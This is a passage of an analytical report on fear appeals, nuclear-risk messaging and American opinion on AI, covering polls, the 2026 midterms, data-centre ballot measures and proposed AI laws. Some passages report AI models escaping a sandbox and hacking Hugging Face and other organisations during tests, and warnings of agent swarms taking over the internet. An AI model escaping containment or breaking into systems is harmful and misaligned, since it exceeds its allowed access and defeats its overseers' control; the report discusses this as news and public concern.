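| About the environment or society, in Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.06 | 52 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to technological risks and the least encouraging. University students made up more than half of the samples in the 2015 analysis, and the effect on them was 0.34. But the gap between students and the general public could be due to chance, and the environmental figure comes from only 11 comparisons.

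The finding about remedies is also tentative, because it comes mostly from comparing different studies, and a message about vaccination may work better simply because vaccination is easy. But it fits the 1946 survey, in which many Americans who weren't worried about the atomic bomb said they could do nothing about it. A treaty or a safety law is harder to promote than a vaccine, because even a fully convinced reader can't adopt it on her own.

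More fear doesn't seem to help after a certain point. In 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no circumstances in which fear appeals generally backfired, though individual messages can backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, increased the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

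### Nuclear winter and retaliation

Few people today know much about nuclear winter. In January 2023, only 3.2% of British and 7.5% of American participants in a Cambridge study said recent media had given them a good understanding of it. Slightly more remembered it from the 1980s. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, tested whether learning about it makes people less willing to support nuclear retaliation.

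Ingram recruited 1,500 people in each country through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. Half of them answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked at two infographics for a minute. The infographics gave estimates from a 2022 paper, which calculated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. Ingram told this group that scientists still disagreed about the scale. The other half saw none of this. Everybody then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized bombs over Ukraine, and said how they wanted their government to respond.

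| Country | Supported a nuclear strike on Russia without the infographics | With the infographics |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| United Kingdom | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |

Ingram presents these as falls of 16% and 13%, though his own counts give 17% and 14%, or only 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. He calls them statistically significant, but on a standard two-sided test of the counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 8% of the time in the American sample and 15% in the British one. With the two countries combined, the figure is about 2%, so the infographics probably did reduce support a little.

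The report's summary emphasises a bigger effect among supporters of the governing parties. Support for retaliation was about a third lower among Democrats and Conservatives who saw the infographics. Among American Democrats, 96 supported retaliation without the infographics and 66 with them. That drop of 30 is larger than the drop of 27 in the whole American sample, because support among other Americans was slightly higher with the infographics (65) than without them (62). Democrats may really have responded differently, perhaps because a Democratic president would have had to make the decision. But when a sample is divided into enough groups, one of them will usually show a large effect by chance.

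Other experiments with nuclear information have had mixed results. Political Violence at Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* reports a study with the polling firm YouGov, which found that learning about the real effects of nuclear weapons can change whether Americans would use them on foreign civilians. In the Ikeda Center's *Nuclear Disarmament*, a researcher gave groups of people different kinds of information about disarmament and found almost no differences in their opinions. People who read about the history and humanitarian side of disarmament thought abolition somewhat more likely than the control group did, but the difference was only marginally significant, and surveys with many questions often produce such results by chance.

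### How firm is the nuclear taboo?

In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 2015, after decades of books, films and protests about nuclear weapons, only 46% thought it had been right, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). This drop doesn't necessarily mean that Americans found the use of nuclear weapons unthinkable, because the polls didn't remind people of the alternative that many had in mind in 1945, an invasion of Japan.

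Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino put a similar choice to a representative sample of Americans in July 2015. In their story, Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The United States can either invade, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to force a surrender. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that when the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, 56% preferred it to the invasion. Another group read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, and 67% of them preferred the bombing.

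The 11-point difference between the groups is the best measure of a specifically nuclear taboo, because only the weapon changed. The taboo wasn't strong enough to produce a majority against the strike. The number of victims mattered surprisingly little. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, about 59% would have backed a president who ordered the strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million.

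Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question from the original survey and also asked it in other ways. They concluded that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong, and that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. The original survey offered only two options, but UMass Amherst reports that when Carpenter and Montgomery let people answer in their own words, most rejected both and suggested alternatives such as negotiation or withdrawal.

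Each result could hold in a different situation. If Congress and the newspapers spent weeks debating a war, people would hear about alternatives, as in the open-ended version. If a president announced one night that he had used the bomb to save 20,000 soldiers, the public would be closer to the position of Sagan and Valentino's participants. Neither experiment can show what the decades of publicity achieved, because nobody put the same scenario to Americans in 1945, when support might have been much higher.

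### Arguments against the ban treaty

People who hear a warning usually hear from its opponents too. Since 2017 the US government has tried to discredit the treaty banning nuclear weapons, even though much of the American public favours disarmament. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested this kind of message on a national sample of 1,219 Americans. Some participants read official criticisms of the treaty, while others learned what particular groups thought of it.

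Both kinds of message could turn people against the treaty. The official arguments were more effective, especially the claims that the treaty would harm security or was a poor way to pursue disarmament through international institutions. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reproduced the main result from the original data. They also found that women responded more to the security argument and men to the institutional one, but this difference needs confirmation because they found it by dividing the sample after the experiment.

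None of the messages had much effect on people's general opposition to nuclear weapons. A government that wants to keep its weapons can therefore agree with the goal of disarmament and attack the particular treaty, without having to persuade voters that the weapons are good. ICAN's evidence about burns and radiation doesn't directly address the claim that the treaty would make Americans less safe.

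### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited participants through Prolific between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain.

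Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about threats to human existence, another about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm. In two of the experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be.

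The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing their rating.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also gave higher ratings for AI's ability to cause present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the best evidence for distraction, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more capable of causing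 present harms than extinction, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the claim that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. But a person filling in a rating scale can give every danger a high score, while an editor has only one front page and a parliamentary committee may have time for only one AI bill this year. Talk of extinction could still push other subjects off the front page or the committee's agenda, and an experiment on individual readers can't detect that.

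### Which dangers of AI get a response

Campaigners also want to know which danger to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, which let the researchers rank the messages.

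Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the main example of misuse, did moderately well, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest groups. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it slightly higher, at fourth. Concentration of power wasn't one of the themes, but inequality is fairly close to it.

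The ranking doesn't show that any message changed people's minds, because there was no control group that saw no messages. One message has to come last even if all 18 work, and people may favour a message about jobs because they already agree with it. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could affect the theme's score. An unpopular message about AI as a therapist lowered the score for mental health. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A popular theme may therefore be a poor way to get people to write to Congress.

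Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the paper recommends this kind of campaign. Part of its explanation is also doubtful. It argues that people avoid messages about extinction because they dislike being reminded of death, and cites *terror management theory*, which describes how people defend themselves against such reminders. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death, and none held up. The paper's own examples of stories that gripped the public are about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. These are also about death, but a parent can imagine losing a child more easily than the end of humanity.

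People may also find the danger of concentrated power easier to grasp when it is described concretely. Clearer Thinking, which runs online studies, asked about 400 people to rate 16 worries about AI. Authoritarian control, such as using AI to monitor and punish a population, was among the top three, along with misinformation and scams. Concentration of power, a separate item, fell in the large group of lower-rated worries. The two ideas overlap a good deal, but authoritarian control describes something a government might do to you.

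### Fear, hope and different demands

The best tone for a warning seems to depend on what the campaigner wants people to do. Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups for an Oxford master's dissertation, reported in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* One group was a control, and the other three each read a different article on how AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening, one described promising work on safety, and one moved from fear to hope.

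| What the study measured | Main result |
|---|---|
| Rating of existential risk | The frightening article raised it most. The share who called the risk extremely high was 9%, against 2% in the control group. |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it. The hopeful one had the highest average, but not by a significant margin. |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The frightening article had the strongest effect. |
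| Intention to read or talk more about the risk | The hopeful and frightening articles both raised it a little. |

People were more likely to support regulation if they thought it would work, much as fear appeals are more persuasive when they offer an effective remedy. Readers also found the frightening article less credible. A campaign for a regulatory agency may therefore need to explain more about what the agency would do, while a campaign for a pause can achieve more with fear alone.

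The study used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results. Johanna also warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on risks from advanced technology, paid for part of the study.

### Who delivers the warning

Nuclear physicists had unusual authority in 1945 because they had built the bomb. In July and August 2026 the research company Engagious tested how people respond to warnings from the heads of AI companies, who might seem to have similar authority now. It played scripts to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the first script, which cited warnings by Elon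 Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Before the second round, details came out about an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked other systems. The new script described the incident instead of quoting the executives. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable.

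This comparison wasn't randomised, so it doesn't show that a real event persuades people better than an executive's prediction, though that is plausible. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and the scripts also differed in other ways. The second script, for example, included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. A better test would randomly assign half of the participants to a script with the executives' predictions and half to one with the incident, and keep everything else the same.

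There is a little other evidence on messengers. *Paper Summary* describes a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on AI. It reports that Americans and Dutch people generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels on this subject. Persuasion depends on more than trust. In the experiment on the nuclear ban treaty, the government's arguments had more effect than learning what other people thought.

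In the first round of focus groups, participants also supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". This is evidence against the view that people must understand a catastrophe before they will demand protection from it. People may want such rules because of concerns about jobs, children or data centres. Conservatives liked these measures better than "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them.

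### What happens after the survey

All the nuclear and AI experiments described here measured what people said, mostly within minutes of a single message. Participants had agreed to take part and were usually paid, so they read articles they might otherwise have scrolled past.

Suppose an article raises support for a safety law from 60% to 68% among its readers. If one adult in ten reads it, national support rises by 0.8 percentage points. If half of the readers it persuaded have changed back a month later, the gain falls to 0.4 points, which is too small for an ordinary poll of 1,000 people to detect. A campaign can repeat its message, but so can its opponents. Engagious tested an optimistic script opposing regulation, and participants found most of its claims weak. An AI company with a large advertising budget could probably commission a more persuasive one.

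Researchers know little about how fast the effects of fear appeals fade. The 2015 meta-analysis includes 244 samples with a known delay between the message and the measurement. Of these, 194 were measured on the same day and only 27 after more than two weeks. The effects were not clearly smaller in the later measurements, but those came from different studies with different messages, so the comparison doesn't show that the same person stays persuaded.

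Behaviour is even harder to measure than lasting belief. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked what people did. Its researchers gave people information about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and found that adding the fear appeal made no difference to how many got vaccinated.

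## Artificial intelligence: surveys, warnings and elections, 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 several researchers and the head of a leading AI company warned Americans that AI might soon escape human control. On 3 November Americans elected a new Congress, and in dozens of places they voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. An experiment can't show what happens when a warning reaches millions of people so soon before they vote.

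### What Americans think of AI

Most Americans were wary of AI well before September. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from that year. In the largest, which the Pew Research Center ran in June, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio of concerned to excited respondents has risen from about two to one in November 2021, when Pew first asked, to more than five to one.

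Pew has slightly changed its wording since 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. Somebody thinking of those examples had less reason to worry than somebody who has since watched a chatbot do part of her job, so some of the change in opinion probably reflects a change in the technology.

All five surveys used *probability samples*, meaning the pollsters picked people at random instead of accepting anyone who signed up. Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a probability sample.

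Even good surveys give different results when they ask different questions. The table adds figures from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which reports a survey by the polling company Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*.

| Survey in 2026 | Question about AI | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
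|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% | 37% chose a middle answer |
| Quinnipiac, September | More harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% | 34% | 13% had no opinion |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society? | 57% | 42% | Almost none |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Bad or good for you personally? | 49% | 50% | Almost none |

Pessimists outnumber optimists almost six to one on Pew's question, but only about four to three when people have to say whether AI is good or bad for society. Americans are evenly split on how it affects them personally, and someone who finds a chatbot useful at work may still think the country would be better off without AI.

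Wording matters even more for the worst dangers. In September, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About two weeks later, only 33% told Ipsos there was a high risk of human extinction. Roser takes the first figure to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is probably true, but people can be concerned about something they think very unlikely, as when a parent worries about a child drowning on holiday. The Ipsos figure is a better guide to how many people take the prospect of extinction seriously. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or increasing economic inequality (54%).

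These questions measure concern much more than awareness. Most people in Engagious's discussion groups that summer had not heard of the Hugging Face incident. But lack of awareness doesn't seem to explain the concern. According to ABC News, 65% of Americans under 30 say AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, even though young people are the keenest users of AI.

Large majorities also want companies to develop AI more slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults think development is too fast and only 8% think it is too slow. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation, conducted the survey. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their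 safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Pollsters rarely find more agreement than that, but slower development was the only drawback the question mentioned. Some of the 86% would change their minds if an opponent of the standards argued that slowing down would help China.

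### Power in few hands

Pollsters ask much less often whether too few people control AI. The closest results concern trust. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who have none. It also found that 52% worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worry more about AI agents doing so on their own.

Neither question quite measures worry about concentration of power. People may distrust an executive because he exaggerates, and those who fear other humans may have terrorists in mind rather than billionaires. When Clearer Thinking asked people to rate concentration of power directly, it was among the lower-rated worries.

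People also have little faith in the politicians who would have to restrain these companies. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither party to do a good job. A voter who fears AI but trusts neither party to handle it has no reason to base her vote on it.

### A resignation and what followed

The September warnings followed several incidents that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in August. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) adds that some observers said people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

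On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He wrote that the rush towards self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". He also said that Anthropic believed itself to be the only responsible AI company and was therefore racing to build superintelligence first (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). If he is right, people who understood the danger well reached the same conclusion as Karnofsky's friend, who had heard only that AI would be powerful.

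Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. The real audience may have been much smaller, because X counts views and one person can account for many of them. It was still far larger than the audience for any petition about nuclear fallout.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had written an influential paper with Anthropic's chief executive in 2016, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

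That Saturday the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He also set out a plan for companies and governments.

Coxon's warning is the easiest of these to take at face value, because he gave up his job to make it. Amodei's motives are harder to read, because slowing down would reduce Anthropic's sales, but a slowdown that bound everybody would make it harder for rivals to overtake the company. Neither man's motives determine whether the danger is real. President Trump called such warnings a "hoax". On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News.

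### Whether opinion moved

Quinnipiac asked one question in the same words before and after the warnings. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In late September, after the hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation, 53% did. With samples of 1,397 and 1,202 people, the results could easily differ by 4 points by chance. The warnings may have increased pessimism by too little to show up in the polls, but a large increase is unlikely.

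YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives a different impression from a poll on 18–21 September. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, the kind of sample Roser left out, but such a panel can still show a trend if its bias stays the same from month to month. Both pollsters could also be right, because Coxon was writing about superintelligence, and a reader who believed all of it might not change their mind about how AI affects their working day.

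Without earlier results for the same question, we can't tell from the 73% who were concerned about human survival whether the warnings raised concern. The warnings may mainly have led people who had been uneasy for years to think about AI more often that autumn.

### How much AI mattered to voters

The morning after the election, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) described voters rebuking technology companies and billionaires. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited anger over data centres with helping the Democrats to win. A week later Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported that AI had come last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

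Other polls gave much higher figures. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports results from AP-NORC and Gallup, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes interviews with people who had just voted.

| Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |
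| Gallup, October | Data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress | 30% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI was among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
| CBS News, exit poll | Data centres were a major factor | Over half |

The differences come mostly from how many issues people could choose. A voter who may name only one will probably name the price of groceries, while one who may name as many as she likes can add AI without leaving anything out. In AP-NORC's October survey, 85% included the economy and 84% the cost of living. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four voters in ten called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

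The 1% is therefore an estimate of the share of votes that AI decided more or less alone. In a House district with 250,000 voters, that is 2,500 people, who could change the result of a very close race if most of them switched sides. But a politician who reads these polls will still worry more about grocery prices.

The parties also gave voters little choice on most AI issues. *Newsweek* rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that the average Republican and the average Democrat were close together on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed widely only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters who opposed data centres therefore usually had a candidate to support, but those who wanted independent tests of AI models might not have.

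### A Democratic wave

Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Trump was unpopular, prices were high and the country was at war with Iran, so Republicans would have expected to lose seats even if data centres had not been an issue.

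This makes it hard to learn much from the candidates who lost. Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, or 87%, were AI boosters. But if 85% of Republicans in close districts were boosters and it made no difference to their voters, about 13 of 15 losers would be boosters anyway. A fair test would compare boosters and sceptics from the same party in similar districts.

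The exit polls have the same problem. CBS News reports that most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats in 2026, but so did most people in many other large groups. In ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), Democrats won 54% to 44% both among households with incomes under $100,000 and among those with more. Most Republicans also told CBS's interviewers that they didn't want a data centre in their area, but they still mostly voted Republican.

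The best evidence that AI as an issue affected a candidate comes from South Carolina. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, beat the Republican senator, Darline Graham, with advertisements about "Data Center Darline". Graham had more AI money behind her than almost any other candidate. But the advertisements accused her of caring more about the president's data centre than about her constituents' bills, so even here AI was part of a message about the cost of living. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Parties choose their messages after expensive research, which suggests that Democratic strategists expected this one to help.

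### Money on both sides

Much of the money came through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Reports of the total differ because they count different things:

- *$250 million* is what super PACs from the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent together, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. About $170 million of it was crypto money.
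- *$79 million* is the AI groups' spending on 68 House and Senate seats. It comes from White's own tracker, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports it. Added to the $170 million, it gives almost exactly the larger total.
- *$100 million* is roughly what the biggest AI network, Leading the Future, said it had behind it when it started in August 2025. It had just over $20 million left after the election.

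Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. AI companies and their founders therefore funded much of both sides of the debate over whether to regulate AI.

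Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had helped to write New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, together nearly 30% of the $79 million. Bores lost even though the group supporting him spent almost twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated one critic but did not gain an ally.

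In November two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham in South Carolina, and she lost too. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Republicans were losing close races everywhere, so these defeats don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

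Win rates are a poor measure of these groups' influence. According to White, Fairshake, the main crypto network, advertised a success rate of about 92%, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Supporting safe candidates does little to change who gets elected, though it may still buy goodwill. White thinks much of the groups' influence comes from legislators' fear of them. Win rates also leave out the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described, such as when a member of Congress avoids an AI bill because she doesn't want to face $8 million of hostile advertising.

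### Forty out of forty-one

The votes on data centres are much better evidence than the races for Congress, because voters were deciding directly on the issue. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. The exception among the 41 contests was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments.

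A national Democratic wave can't easily explain this. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, sees little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions, and the exit polls support his view. Trump seems to affect opinion somewhat. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a survey in which half of Americans backed building more data centres, but fewer did when the question mentioned the president. That may have increased opposition among Democrats, but it can't explain why Republicans also voted no.

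The figure of 40 out of 41 also makes the opposition look more unanimous than it is, because these questions tend to reach the ballot in places where a company wants to build and people are already angry. In a national Quinnipiac poll in September, 72% said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community and 21% said they would support one.

### What people were angry about

Opposition to data centres grew before most people had heard of Jacob Coxon. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) says that a September 2025 poll by the climate news site Heatmap found the public evenly split. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition in Annenberg Public Policy Center polls rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% that summer. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by Volcovici and Lange, 64% of Americans said that building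 data centres rapidly was not mainly a good thing. The September warnings may have added to this opposition, but they can't have started it.

In the Reuters survey, 77% worried that data centres would raise the cost of electricity, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. But this may not be what people care about most. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a poll in which the best predictor of support for a nearby data centre was whether people thought it would make their community a better or worse place to live. This probably explains opposition better than electricity prices do, though it is less specific because it covers noise, traffic, pollution and jobs.

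Jobs also came up repeatedly. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When he explained that data centres run satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years and taking on debt to learn a trade that AI would then take over. He thought voters were angry more about a world moving too fast and out of their control than about any one thing.

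A feeling of lost control partly resembles Coxon's warning, but it leads to different demands. A family that fears for its electricity supply will be satisfied if the company builds its own power station. Persily thinks AI executives' public warnings about jobs and other dangers made people more anxious, which may have affected how they saw the buildings. There is little evidence that fear of human extinction changed many votes.

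The data-centre campaigns resemble the suburban revolt against nuclear missiles in 1969, which also began near people's homes. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor who works on the Quinnipiac poll, thinks that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address".

The events of 1969 also show a limit of local opposition, because Nixon could satisfy the suburbs by moving the missiles. An AI company that loses a vote in Edgewater can likewise build in another county or country, and its models will be no safer. If enough places refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow the whole industry but would not cause any additional models to be tested.

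### What governments and companies had done by December

By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no law to regulate the most advanced AI, but its members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

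| Proposal | Who is behind it | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

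Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Amodei's timetable is right, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet before then.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to enact a bill. Three months is too short to call the warnings a failure. Gilens and Page allowed four years for each proposal to be adopted, and even very popular ones failed more often than not.

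The government's strongest action came before the September warnings. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how officials also got OpenAI to limit a release at first. The administration took both steps without a new law and with little public explanation. Officials can evidently restrain an AI company without pressure from worried voters, but without a law, later officials can lift the restraint with as little explanation.

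On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they would measure how far AI exceeds human ability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

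Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He added that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This could make a model much better at hacking without changing how well it predicts ordinary text.

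Kaplan's objection is strong, and backing it up took a company's own unpublished figures, which a senator or a newspaper would not have had. Brockman is asking for limits while helping to fund Leading the Future. These positions are consistent if he wants the companies to agree on limits among themselves, but 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they support independent standards.
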